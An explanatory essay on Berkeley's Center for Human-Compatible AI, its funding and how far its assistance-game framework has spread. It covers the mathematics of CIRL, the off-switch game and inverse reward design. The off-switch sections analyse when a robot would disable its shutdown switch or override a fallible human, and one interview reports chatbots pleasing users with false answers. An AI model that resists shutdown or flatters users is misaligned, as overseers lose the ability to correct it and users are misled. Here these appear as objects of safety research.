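# The Center for Human-Compatible AI as an academic route for assistance-game ideas

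## The grants, the center and three ways an idea can spread

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how to build AI systems that reliably act in people's interests. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, founded it in August 2016, with the funder Open Philanthropy as its main backer. The center's best-known idea is the assistance game, in which a machine works for a person whose goals it does not fully know. Open Philanthropy hoped that a center at a major university would help make AI safety a normal part of machine learning, the study of systems that learn from data and experience. After ten years, there are enough papers, graduates, courses and products to examine whether the assistance game has become a normal part of the field, and whether the grants contributed much to that.

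### Who started the center and who paid

Russell could get a hearing without a center. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook used by more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. But he lacked long-term money for a group. That money arrived on August 29, 2016, the date on CHAI's short notice of the launch grant, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016).

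In its description of the grant, Open Philanthropy named seven professors who would work with Russell: Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Griffiths is a psychologist, and the others are computer scientists with established careers in fields such as robotics, planning and game theory. This probably helped the center's early papers with reviewers, because the papers came from people who already published in the usual venues.

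The launch grant was about $5.6 million over five years, and *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) describes it as the center's primary funding. CHAI's *About* also lists as sponsors the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies), the Leverhulme Trust (a British research funder) and CITRIS (a University of California technology institute). According to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy had given over $17.1 million by June 2022, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds had given roughly $0.9 million between them. Open Philanthropy gave far more than any other donor on that list, so any argument about what philanthropy achieved at CHAI mostly concerns its grants.

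The funder, Open Philanthropy, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) dated its first work on AI safety to 2015, a year before the CHAI grant. It made the launch grant and the later ones up to 2022 as Open Philanthropy, so the older name fits them better.

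### Rewards, and learning them from behavior

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical score for how well it did, and over many attempts shifts toward actions that bring higher total scores. The rule that produces the scores is the reward function. For a delivery robot, a designer might write a reward function that gives ten points for each parcel delivered to the right door and subtracts one point for each minute on the road. The robot learns which streets to use by trying them. It may also learn to save a minute by cutting across flower beds, because the designer included no penalty for that.

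Russell worries about this gap between what a designer writes down and what people care about. In Piper's interview *AI could be a disaster for humanity* (2019), he called it the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. One of his modern versions is a machine with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible. The quickest method is to run medical trials on millions of people at once, which means giving them cancer first. Piper asked whether designers could just write down all the things they don't want. Russell answered that people have been writing tax law for 6,000 years and companies still find ways around it. A more capable machine makes the problem worse because it is better at finding loopholes.

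In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches behavior and infers a reward function, rather than receiving a reward function and producing behavior. *The Specification Trap* (2025) traces the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Russell and describes it as finding the reward that would make the observed behavior optimal. If a driver slows near a school every morning even though the road is clear, a program watching her might conclude that avoiding even a small chance of hitting a child matters a lot to her. The program doesn't need her to say how much it matters, which she might not be able to do.

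This helps with goals that nobody can write down in full, but it leaves two problems. The person behaves as if no one were watching, so she does nothing to make her wishes easier to infer. And if the machine settles on one inferred reward and the inference is wrong, it has the King Midas problem again, because it single-mindedly pursues a goal she doesn't want.

### The assistance game in outline

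An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine, and both are scored on the person's reward. Only the person knows what that reward is. The machine starts with guesses about it, some more likely than others, and has to act well while still unsure. Suppose a robot is clearing a kitchen counter and comes to a chipped mug. A robot with the fixed goal of an empty counter throws the mug out. A robot in an assistance game has to allow for the chance that the mug is a keepsake, so it may do better to set the mug aside or ask. If the owner grabs its arm, that is evidence about what the owner wants, which gives the robot a reason to stop. The owner also has a reason to show or tell the robot what matters, since they share the same reward.

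Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues first stated the idea formally in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and called it by that name, or CIRL for short. The later term "assistance game" is now more common, but researchers still treat the two as the same thing. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) does so, and extends the framework to a setting where person and machine play repeatedly and learn as they go.

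The CIRL paper appeared in June 2016, about two months before the center opened, and its first author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had been a doctoral student at Berkeley since 2013. So Open Philanthropy paid for more students, more papers and a place where people interested in the problem could find each other, rather than for the original idea.

### Three routes

An idea like this can leave the group that invented it in several ways, and funders have to choose which to pay for.

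The academic route is the one Open Philanthropy took with CHAI. A funder supports a university center, the center publishes papers and trains students, and the students take the idea to their next jobs. Hadfield-Menell, for example, finished his doctorate in 2020 and became an assistant professor at MIT, where he now has his own students, according to CHAI's *Our People*. One of them, Julian Yocum, took his master's degree there and then came to CHAI as a doctoral student in 2024. Field-building grants aim to create this kind of loop, but counting the people in it can overstate how far the idea has spread. Yocum's listed interests are AI cognition and the theory of deep learning, with no mention of assistance games.

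On the independent route, a funder supports researchers or nonprofits outside both universities and AI companies. FAR AI, an AI safety research organization that Adam Gleave founded, is an example. Such a group can hire without waiting for an admissions cycle and can drop a line of work when it stops producing useful results. But it doesn't grant degrees, and its staff don't normally teach undergraduates.

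In the laboratory route, a company that builds AI models hires people who favor an idea, and they build it into its systems. Rohin Shah, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, worked during his doctorate on systems that learn to assist a user without knowing at first what the user wants. The route also requires that something from that research end up in a model, which is much harder for outsiders to see than a hire.

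Gleave, Shah and Hadfield-Menell were all doctoral students at CHAI. The routes therefore overlap, and it would be easy to count the same person twice, once for the university that trained them and once for the organization that hired them. A cleaner comparison needs people who reached the same ideas without CHAI training, or an account of what each stage added. A simple tally will also tend to favor the academic route, because universities publish papers, theses and course pages, while a company's training methods may stay private.

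### What would count as mainstream

People use "mainstream machine learning" so loosely that two readers can agree on every fact about assistance games and still disagree about whether the idea reached the mainstream. Four separate tests make the question easier to settle.

- The conference test asks whether selective machine learning conferences accept papers on the idea. Acceptance means that a few expert reviewers found a paper sound and interesting. It says little about what anyone did with the paper afterwards.
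- The extension test asks whether researchers with no tie to CHAI have built on the idea, for instance by proving something new about it, writing a better algorithm or running an experiment. A passing citation is not enough.
- The teaching test asks whether ordinary courses and textbooks cover the idea, including courses by lecturers who do not specialize in AI safety.
- The deployment test asks whether systems that people actually use contain the idea. For assistance games, this means a machine that stays uncertain about what its user wants and lets that uncertainty guide its actions. A chatbot that sometimes asks a clarifying question might be doing this, or might simply have learned that people like such questions.

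Two of these tests are harder to apply than they look. CHAI lists affiliates at Brown, Oxford, Toronto, Arizona State and elsewhere, so a paper from a distant university can still be by someone affiliated with the center. The extension test therefore requires checking authors' names as well as their universities. Russell co-writes the field's standard textbook and can put his own ideas in it, so for the teaching test, a lecturer's decision to spend a class on assistance games is better evidence than a section in the book.

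The CIRL paper was accepted quickly, but acceptance plainly did not lead to adoption. The 2016 meeting of NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the leading machine learning conferences, accepted *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a poster, so the idea passed the conference test within months. Yet in ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, a November 2026 interview with Estonia's public broadcaster, Russell was still recommending the central principle as a remedy. He said that training leads today's chatbots to please their users, even with false answers, and that a framework in which an AI is never fully certain of its objective could prevent this. So by the account of its best-known advocate, the idea had not passed the deployment test ten years later. Russell has a reason to draw the contrast sharply, since the alternative is his own, and his account doesn't establish what the companies have built.

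Conversely, a company can put a method into a product with millions of users without submitting a paper on it to any conference.

### CHAI at the end of 2026

Russell still directs the center, according to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, a report on a talk he gave in November 2026. Mark Nitzberg, who earlier built companies in computer vision and other fields, is executive director. CHAI's stated mission is to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems." Russell (2023), in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, explained that people must be able to prove a system will work across a wide range of expected and unexpected situations, and that it is not enough for the system to seem to work. This mission is much more ambitious than getting one framework into the mainstream, because an idea could pass all four tests without changing the direction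 of most AI research.

CHAI is mid-sized for an academic group. It lists 10 faculty members, 3 staff, 6 researchers, 7 research fellows and 21 graduate students. These numbers are approximate because some entries are years out of date (one professor "will be joining" Princeton in July 2018). Six of the seven professors from the launch grant, all except Halpern, are still on the faculty list. The only annual report in the menu of CHAI's website covers the year to May 2023. In that year, the center's student researchers published 32 papers and four students finished doctorates.

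Much of this work has nothing to do with assistance games. Three of the 21 graduate students, Arnaud Fickinger, Cassidy Laidlaw and Mark Bedaywi, mention them by name in their profiles. That is a low estimate, since short profiles may leave things out and other students work on neighboring problems such as learning human preferences. But assistance games take up only half of one line in the list of fifteen topics in the call for posters for CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026), an event for about 250 invited people. One of the results Russell highlighted in 2023, from a paper accepted at the ICML conference that year, was a simple strategy for beating Go programs that play better than any human. The result was a success for the center and supported the case that deep learning systems fail in odd ways, but it didn't show whether machine learning researchers had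 taken up the assistance game.

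## How an assistance game works

Many AI systems help people whose goals they don't fully know, but most are not assistance games, which have a few distinguishing mathematical features. Several of these features predate CHAI, so a later paper can include them without drawing on the center's work.

### The forerunners

Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to LessWrong's entry on the subject, his reasons included that a person's or animal's reward function can't be observed directly, and that a machine learning from demonstrations may do better if it first works out what the demonstrator wants. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Russell also saw that the problem has no unique answer. Even perfect information about optimal behavior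 leaves many possible rewards. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behavior, since no action could then be a mistake.

Two years later, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* described the whole set of rewards that fit a given behavior and gave three algorithms for inferring one. Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 method combines prior knowledge with demonstrations to produce a probability distribution over possible rewards. In both papers, the machine still only observes.

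Another line of work, mostly at Oregon State University, gave the machine a part in the task. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) expanded a model that Fern and colleagues first presented in 2007. At the start of each episode, a user picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and keeps it to the end. The assistant sees the user's actions but not the goal, takes turns with the user, and tries to maximize the user's reward. In one test, the assistant predicted which computer folder the user was heading for and offered shortcuts.

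The ideas of a hidden goal, a shared reward and behavior as evidence of the goal were all in print before the Berkeley paper. The Oregon model lacks a user who adapts to the assistant. Its user follows a fixed rule that gives the probability of each action for each goal and situation, so she never chooses an action to help the assistant infer her goal.

### The definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player. They also wanted to rule out a silly result of plain inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot watches someone make coffee every morning, adopts the inferred reward as its own, and tries to get coffee for itself. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the robot's objective is always to maximize the human's reward, however much the robot learns.

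They define a game as a tuple, meaning a list of parts that together settle everything about it:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of world states. For the robot clearing a kitchen counter, a state records where each object is.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot. The two sets can differ.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
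- Θ (capital theta) is the set of possible reward parameters. The actual one, θ, captures what the human cares about, such as how much the chipped mug is worth to her. Only she sees it.
- R is the reward function. It turns a state, both actions and θ into a single number, which counts for both players.
- P₀ is the prior, a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ. Both players know it.
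- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

An ordinary reinforcement learning problem has states, one set of actions, transitions, a reward function and a discount factor. An assistance game adds a second set of actions, a parameter inside the reward function, and a prior over that parameter. Hadfield-Menell showed the two lists side by side in *The Off Switch*, a 2016 talk.

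The game starts with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ, which stays fixed throughout the game. In each round, both players observe the current state, choose their actions, receive the reward and see what the other did. T then produces the next state. The robot can't observe the reward during play, because that would reveal θ.

Later papers vary these rules. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) have the human move first in each round, so that the robot can respond at once. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* lets the human's preference change from round to round and lets the assistant see its reward after acting. All three versions keep the common payoff and the hidden parameter.

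The common payoff gives the human a reason to teach the robot, as with the mug. But it also means that her actions both earn reward directly and give the robot information, and the best action for one purpose may be poor for the other.

### Why the robot only needs its belief

A Markov decision process is the standard model of one agent choosing step by step when it can see everything relevant. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the situation is hidden and the agent gets only clues about it. For example, a doctor treating an unclear illness can see the symptoms but not the disease, and each treatment may both help the patient and narrow down the diagnosis. The doctor can act well by keeping a belief, which is a probability for each possible disease, and revising it after every test.

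The problem generally gets much harder when two agents know different things, because each has to allow for everything the other might have seen. General algorithms for such problems take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a CIRL game avoids the worst of this difficulty because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't.

The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees the states and all the actions, but not θ. Before each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "if the mug matters, move it, and otherwise leave it." The human applies the rule using her own θ. This turns the game into a POMDP with the coordinator as the single agent, where each hidden state is a world state paired with a value of θ. There are |S| × |Θ| such pairs, so a kitchen with 100 possible arrangements and 10 possible rewards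 gives 1,000.

It follows that the two players can do as well as possible with policies that look only at the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The robot doesn't need to store the history, because the belief already contains everything useful in it. Bayes' rule does the updating:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability that a human with that θ would act as she did

Suppose the robot thinks the mug has a 30 percent chance of being a keepsake and a 70 percent chance of being junk. Its owner then pushes the mug to the back of the counter, which she would do 80 percent of the time with a keepsake and 10 percent of the time with junk. The products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for a keepsake and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for junk, so the robot's belief that the mug is a keepsake rises to 0.24/0.31, or about 77 percent. It makes no difference afterwards whether the robot reached 77 percent through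 one strong clue or several weak ones.

The update only works if the robot knows how a human with each θ would behave. The theorem assumes that the players could agree on their policies before the human sees θ, which would give the robot this knowledge. A new owner and a new robot have made no such agreement, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that finding the best pair of policies is not the same as solving this coordination problem.

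The POMDP can also be very large. If the human has 5 actions and there are 10 possible rewards, the coordinator must choose among 5¹⁰ rules, nearly ten million, in every round. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed an exponential factor from the computation required, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) addresses a building game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

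### Paperclips and staples

A small example in the 2016 paper shows why it matters that the human is a player. The human values a paperclip at θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple at 1 − θ. She moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. It doesn't know θ and starts by treating every value as equally likely.

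An expert, in the sense used in inverse reinforcement learning, does whatever brings the most reward on her own turn. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if θ is above 0.5, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects an expert and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. It will get no more evidence, so its best plan is to act as if θ were 0.25, the average of that range, and make 90 staples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this averaging rule for any game in which the robot learns first and then acts alone, by extending a result of Ramachandran and Amir.

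Now suppose that θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples.

| Human makes | Worth now | Robot then makes | Worth later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

Making one of each lowers her payoff by 0.02 on her own turn and raises it by 4.1 on the robot's. The expert move correctly shows which item she prefers, but not how weak that preference is, and the robot's choice depends on its strength.

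By the same calculation, she should depart from expert behavior whenever θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × (1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is always worth 51, so the mixed choice is better once θ passes 41/92. The upper limit follows by symmetry. This holds even though the robot expects an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that expert demonstrations are not, in general, the best way to teach, and that designers should expect experienced users to stop giving them.

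The example proves the point, but the difference it shows is small. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises from 69 with an expert to about 69.3 with a teacher, because θ rarely falls in the narrow range where the two behave differently.

### Teaching on a grid

Teaching made a much bigger difference in the paper's experiment, in which a simulated robot moves around a grid. The value of each square depends on how close it is to certain landmarks. Both players know where the landmarks are, but only the human knows how much each one is worth, from −1 to 1. She steers for the first half of the game while the robot watches and applies a standard inverse reinforcement learning method, and then the robot steers for the second half.

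Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of steering on 500 randomly drawn rewards, with 3 landmarks and with 10. The expert maximizes reward during her own half. In their illustrated example, she goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little besides where that spot is. The teacher gives up some reward to choose a path whose features resemble what the robot would expect from someone with her θ. In the same example, she visits both good areas.

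They scored each method by regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew θ from the start. With 3 landmarks, regret fell from 11.3 after expert demonstrations to 0.2 after teaching. With 10 landmarks, it fell from 16.1 to 4.3. The squared error in the robot's estimate of θ fell only from 15.3 to 13.3 with 10 landmarks, so teaching seems to have conveyed mainly the parts of θ that affect where to go. The gap in regret between the two methods was only slightly larger with 10 landmarks than with 3 (11.8, against 11.1), and teaching removed a smaller share of the regret, although the paper calls the gap especially large with 10 landmarks.

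Both "humans" were programs, and the teaching program was designed around the robot's method of learning. The experiment is good evidence that informative demonstrations can greatly help a robot learn, but it did not test whether ordinary people would give them.

Teaching can also fail because of the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, a person who wants an L could sensibly add the next block on top or at the side, while a person who wants the other shape has to add it at the side. Suppose the robot is 75 percent confident in the L, and the person, who wants the other shape, adds a block at the side. A robot that expects the person to act like an expert working alone calculates that someone building an L would do this half the time and someone building the other shape would always do it. Its belief in the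 other shape rises from 25 percent to only 40 percent, so it finishes the L. Adding a block on top would also have led to an L, so the person cannot prevent this outcome on that turn.

A robot that expects to be taught draws a stronger conclusion. Someone who wanted an L and knew the robot was watching would have put the block on top, since only L-builders do that. So a block at the side indicates the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot's interpretation pragmatic and the person's behavior pedagogic. They prove that in a certain class of games, combining the two lets the robot identify the goal in a single step. The robot must either be right that the person is trying to be informative or lose little when she isn't.

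### The off switch

The person building with blocks couldn't correct the robot through her actions. Switching a machine off is a more drastic correction, and a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent it, because a robot sent for coffee can't fetch the coffee once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot would choose not to disable its off switch.

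The robot is considering an action that would be worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can bypass her and act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

If she chooses rationally, she allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0, written max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, whatever U turns out to be, so the same is true on average:

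E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over the robot's belief. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem about the value of information, which says that a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by getting free information before choosing. In this case, the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is above or below zero.

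Suppose a household robot could clear out the garage. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the owner will be pleased, which is worth +50, and a 0.4 probability that it will throw away things she wanted, which is worth −40. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 40 = 14. Waiting for her to approve or veto the plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30. The difference of 16 is the average loss that her veto prevents.

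The result depends on the human usually choosing correctly. Say she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the value of U. Waiting is then worth 30 × (1 − e) − 16 × e, or 30 − 46e. This equals 14 when e is 16/46, about 0.35. The robot should wait if she errs less often than that, but it serves her better by ignoring the switch if she errs more often. Sometimes we would want it to ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child a big red off switch.

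A robot that is certain of an action's value has much less reason to defer to an owner who makes mistakes. Suppose it is certain that clearing the garage is worth exactly 14, the same as the average before. If its owner is perfectly rational, acting and waiting are equally good. If there is any chance that she will wrongly stop it, it should act. The first robot had a reason to defer because it was uncertain about the value, and a system that replaces its belief with a single best estimate loses that reason.

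The original paper models human error more realistically, with mistakes more common when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait comes to

σ² × (how strongly her permission responds to U) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot's best guess)

Uncertainty raises the first term, and confidence that the action is good or that it is bad raises the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Adding more uncertainty makes it more deferential but less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that in the model the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide.

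It also matters that the human's choice depends on U. In his talk, Hadfield-Menell contrasted this with a model in which shutdown happens with a fixed probability, like a lightning strike. If the owner allowed the garage plan 60 percent of the time regardless of its merits, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, less than acting. Under such a model, the robot never has a positive reason to keep its switch working.

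Other papers recast the same argument. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models it as a standard game of incomplete information, in which Nature draws U and shows it only to the human. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates a preference, and the robot uses it to estimate her utilities before deciding whether to defer. In both games, the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if she is fallible, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utilities.

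### A written reward as evidence

The human's behavior in these examples is a demonstration, a block or a press of a switch. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to the reward function an engineer writes. The paper treats that function as a clue to what she wants, to be interpreted in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

"Inverse Reward Design" uses the example of a robot that should reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. The designer tests her reward function on maps of dirt and grass, and it works. The robot then meets lava, which she had not considered. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it. A robot that uses inverse reward design considers which other rewards would have worked equally well on the designer's maps. Neither a heavy penalty nor a bonus for lava would have changed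 the robot's behavior on those maps, so the written reward gives no evidence about whether lava is good or bad.

That uncertainty is useful only if it affects the robot's plan. If the robot averaged over all the possible rewards, it would behave exactly like a robot that was certain of the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had it plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible rewards. In their simulations it entered lava less often than the literal robot, even when it had no sensor built to recognize lava. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to sort terrain into the designer's categories, because it could then mistake lava for the target. A robot that plans for the worst and avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, so the researchers suggest that it ask the designer.

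### Three marks to look for

Three features of a model are a better guide to whether it is an assistance game than its label is, because a paper can use the term loosely or build an assistance game under a different name.

**The machine stays uncertain about the reward while it acts.** The range of rewards it considers possible must affect what it does during the task, so uncertainty only during training isn't enough. A useful check is whether something the person does late in the task could still change the machine's plan. Inverse reinforcement learning that settles on one reward and then optimizes it fails this check. So does the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains against one fitted reward model. As the lava example shows, even a full probability distribution over rewards doesn't help if the machine plans for the average and can't receive further evidence.

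**The human is modeled as a player.** She chooses her actions with the machine in mind. In the equations, her policy either takes the machine's belief as an input or is a best response to the machine's policy. The model of Fern and colleagues has the other two features but lacks this one, because its user follows a fixed rule. Inverse reward design is a borderline case because the designer chooses a reward with the robot's response in mind, but she writes it once, expects the robot to take it literally, and plays no further part.

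The machine updates its estimate of what a person wants based on what she does. Some good assistants don't work this way. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) builds on empowerment, in which an assistant tries to increase a person's influence over what happens next. One reason for this approach is that even a slightly wrong reward can lead an assistant to do harm. The method addresses the same practical problem as CIRL, and the paper discusses assistance games as related work, but the assistant has no θ to learn about.

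## Four accounts of how far the academic route succeeded

People who know CHAI's work disagree about what its first decade achieved. Some think the academic route did what Open Philanthropy hoped. Others think the center spread people and respectability but little of its mathematics. A third view is that AI companies made learning from human preferences normal without much help from Berkeley, and a fourth is that the assistance game had defects no route could have overcome. These views overlap, and few people hold any of them in pure form. This section states each at full strength because they lead to different expectations about the money, the papers, the graduates and the products.

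### The route worked

Open Philanthropy made the case for this account in advance, when it described the 2016 grant. It expected a center to make it easier to enter the field, because researchers curious about AI safety could discuss and learn about it there. Ideally, more of them would end up working on it. A center might also let people already in the field spend more time on it and do better work.

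The next premise was the hope that a well-funded center would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI, so that doctoral students could study AI safety as an ordinary specialty.

Open Philanthropy also appealed to the history of new fields. It was still investigating how fields get started, but had the impression that successful philanthropic efforts to build them very commonly include new academic centers. To show that centers help, it would need to compare these efforts with failed ones, where centers could be just as common.

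Finally, Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than Russell, and it considered him an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field. If the grant's results depended mainly on these qualities, the same grant to a less prominent professor might have achieved much less.

None of these reasons depends on the assistance game. The suggested research topics included inverse reinforcement learning and the structure of human values, but not the assistance game by name. Open Philanthropy's numerical forecast covered only the center's spending and reputation. Open Philanthropy could therefore be right on every point even if work on the assistance game made no progress.

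Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, contrasted the "standard model" of AI, in which a machine has a fixed and known objective, with a "new model" in which the machine is uncertain about the reward. The assistance game is one formal version of the new model. Russell wrote that the new model had to become the normal approach in the mainstream rather than stay within a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community."

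CHAI therefore aimed most of its research papers at the most selective conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in machine learning and HRI in human-robot interaction. Reviewers there may have no interest in AI safety, so their approval means more than that of like-minded people at a workshop. Russell believed that the papers had helped make AI safety a respectable field within mainstream AI. Russell (2022) repeated this statement of belief word for word in *CHAI Progress Report*.

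The 2020 report also lists four goals for CHAI's dealings with other researchers:

- connecting people who share its moral concern about existential and other large-scale risks
- recruiting serious intellectual interest in safety, within AI and in other disciplines
- making the subject legitimate
- engaging with other risks to society as a whole

The plan was to gain legitimacy by being open, in papers and talks, about wanting to reduce risk. If a selective conference accepts a Berkeley paper that openly discusses losing control of AI, a student elsewhere can raise the same worry in a paper or a grant proposal with less fear of ridicule.

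CHAI could point to some signs of progress. According to Russell, the committee that admits doctoral students to Berkeley's AI laboratory had noticed more applicants naming CHAI in their statements, although several CHAI professors sat on that committee. The annual workshop grew from 30 people in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it met online. A little over half of the 2020 participants said the workshop had led them to make significant changes to their work. But past participants recommend the guests, so most of them probably sympathized with CHAI already.

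A theorem about cooperation between computer programs is a more concrete example of what a university center can add, though it isn't about assistance games. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent nonprofit in Berkeley, had conjectured the result but struggled to state it rigorously enough for peer review. Andrew Critch began formalizing it at MIRI and got it through peer review at CHAI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019.

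The most favorable outside verdict comes from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their charitable giving. In *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, it called CHAI one of the best donation opportunities for people concerned about AI safety and argued that academic legitimacy is especially valuable for such a controversial subject. It also praised the jobs CHAI's alumni had found and counted three of the center's NeurIPS papers among the AI safety papers best received by machine learning researchers.

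Founders Pledge's assessment is less independent of Open Philanthropy than it appears, because it relied on the expertise and background research of current and former Open Philanthropy staff. Founders Pledge also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had given it several unrelated grants. It credited the CIRL paper with a proof that the resulting systems necessarily defer to humans, but that claim is too strong, because a robot in the off-switch game can do better by ignoring a person who makes too many mistakes.

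In October 2022, the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, funded a CHAI workshop on provably safe and beneficial AI, a sign of acceptance from outside this circle. The workshop had 51 attendees, and *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) described it as the center's first government-funded workshop.

By the standard CHAI set for itself, a long list of accepted papers would only begin to show that the academic route worked for assistance games in particular. In 2020, Russell thought the broad AI community was unlikely to abandon the standard model without convincing evidence that the new one could replace it in practice. He suggested trying the new model in recommender systems (the programs that choose what to show people online), digital assistants, personal robots, financial advice and design software. He also said researchers would have to rebuild many branches of AI, including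 search, planning and reinforcement learning, to allow for uncertain objectives.

### People and respectability spread, but not the method

On this account, CHAI deserves credit for training researchers and making AI safety easier to discuss, but it did little to change how people build AI. The view has no clear advocate, although parts of it appear in several assessments of the center.

It is plausible partly because a researcher's skills transfer to a new job more easily than a framework does. A doctoral student leaves CHAI with technical training, contacts, publishing experience and a sense of which problems matter, all of which are useful in almost any AI safety job. Knowing how to solve an assistance game is useful only if the next job involves something like one.

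*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, by the AI safety researchers Thomas and Eli (2022), summarized CHAI's approach as improving CIRL plus "many other independent approaches." Thomas thought CIRL might make sense for AI not based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. But he was about 95 percent confident that deep learning would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The other CHAI work he said he liked was a method, unrelated to assistance games, for measuring how far a neural network divides into separate modules.

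Their survey has separate entries for two groups that CHAI graduates lead. It describes Hadfield-Menell's laboratory at MIT as working on reward specification and norms, and FAR as a place to develop new research agendas and support existing researchers. Neither description mentions CIRL. Thomas and Eli say they were not very familiar with most academic work on alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want). Their survey is therefore better evidence of how safety researchers outside universities saw CHAI than of what other academics did with its ideas.

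CHAI's 2023 description of itself also fits this account fairly well. Russell listed assistance games as one of five areas of published work, along with recommender systems, robustness to attack, cooperation among agents and the social effects of AI. He called the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 a turning point and an important opportunity for CHAI to pay more attention to regulation.

A funder that wants many capable safety researchers ten years from now should prefer people who can drop a framework when the technology changes. By Open Philanthropy's premises, a center that produced such people would have succeeded even if all of them had stopped working on assistance games, but it would have fallen short of CHAI's own aim of making a new model the norm.

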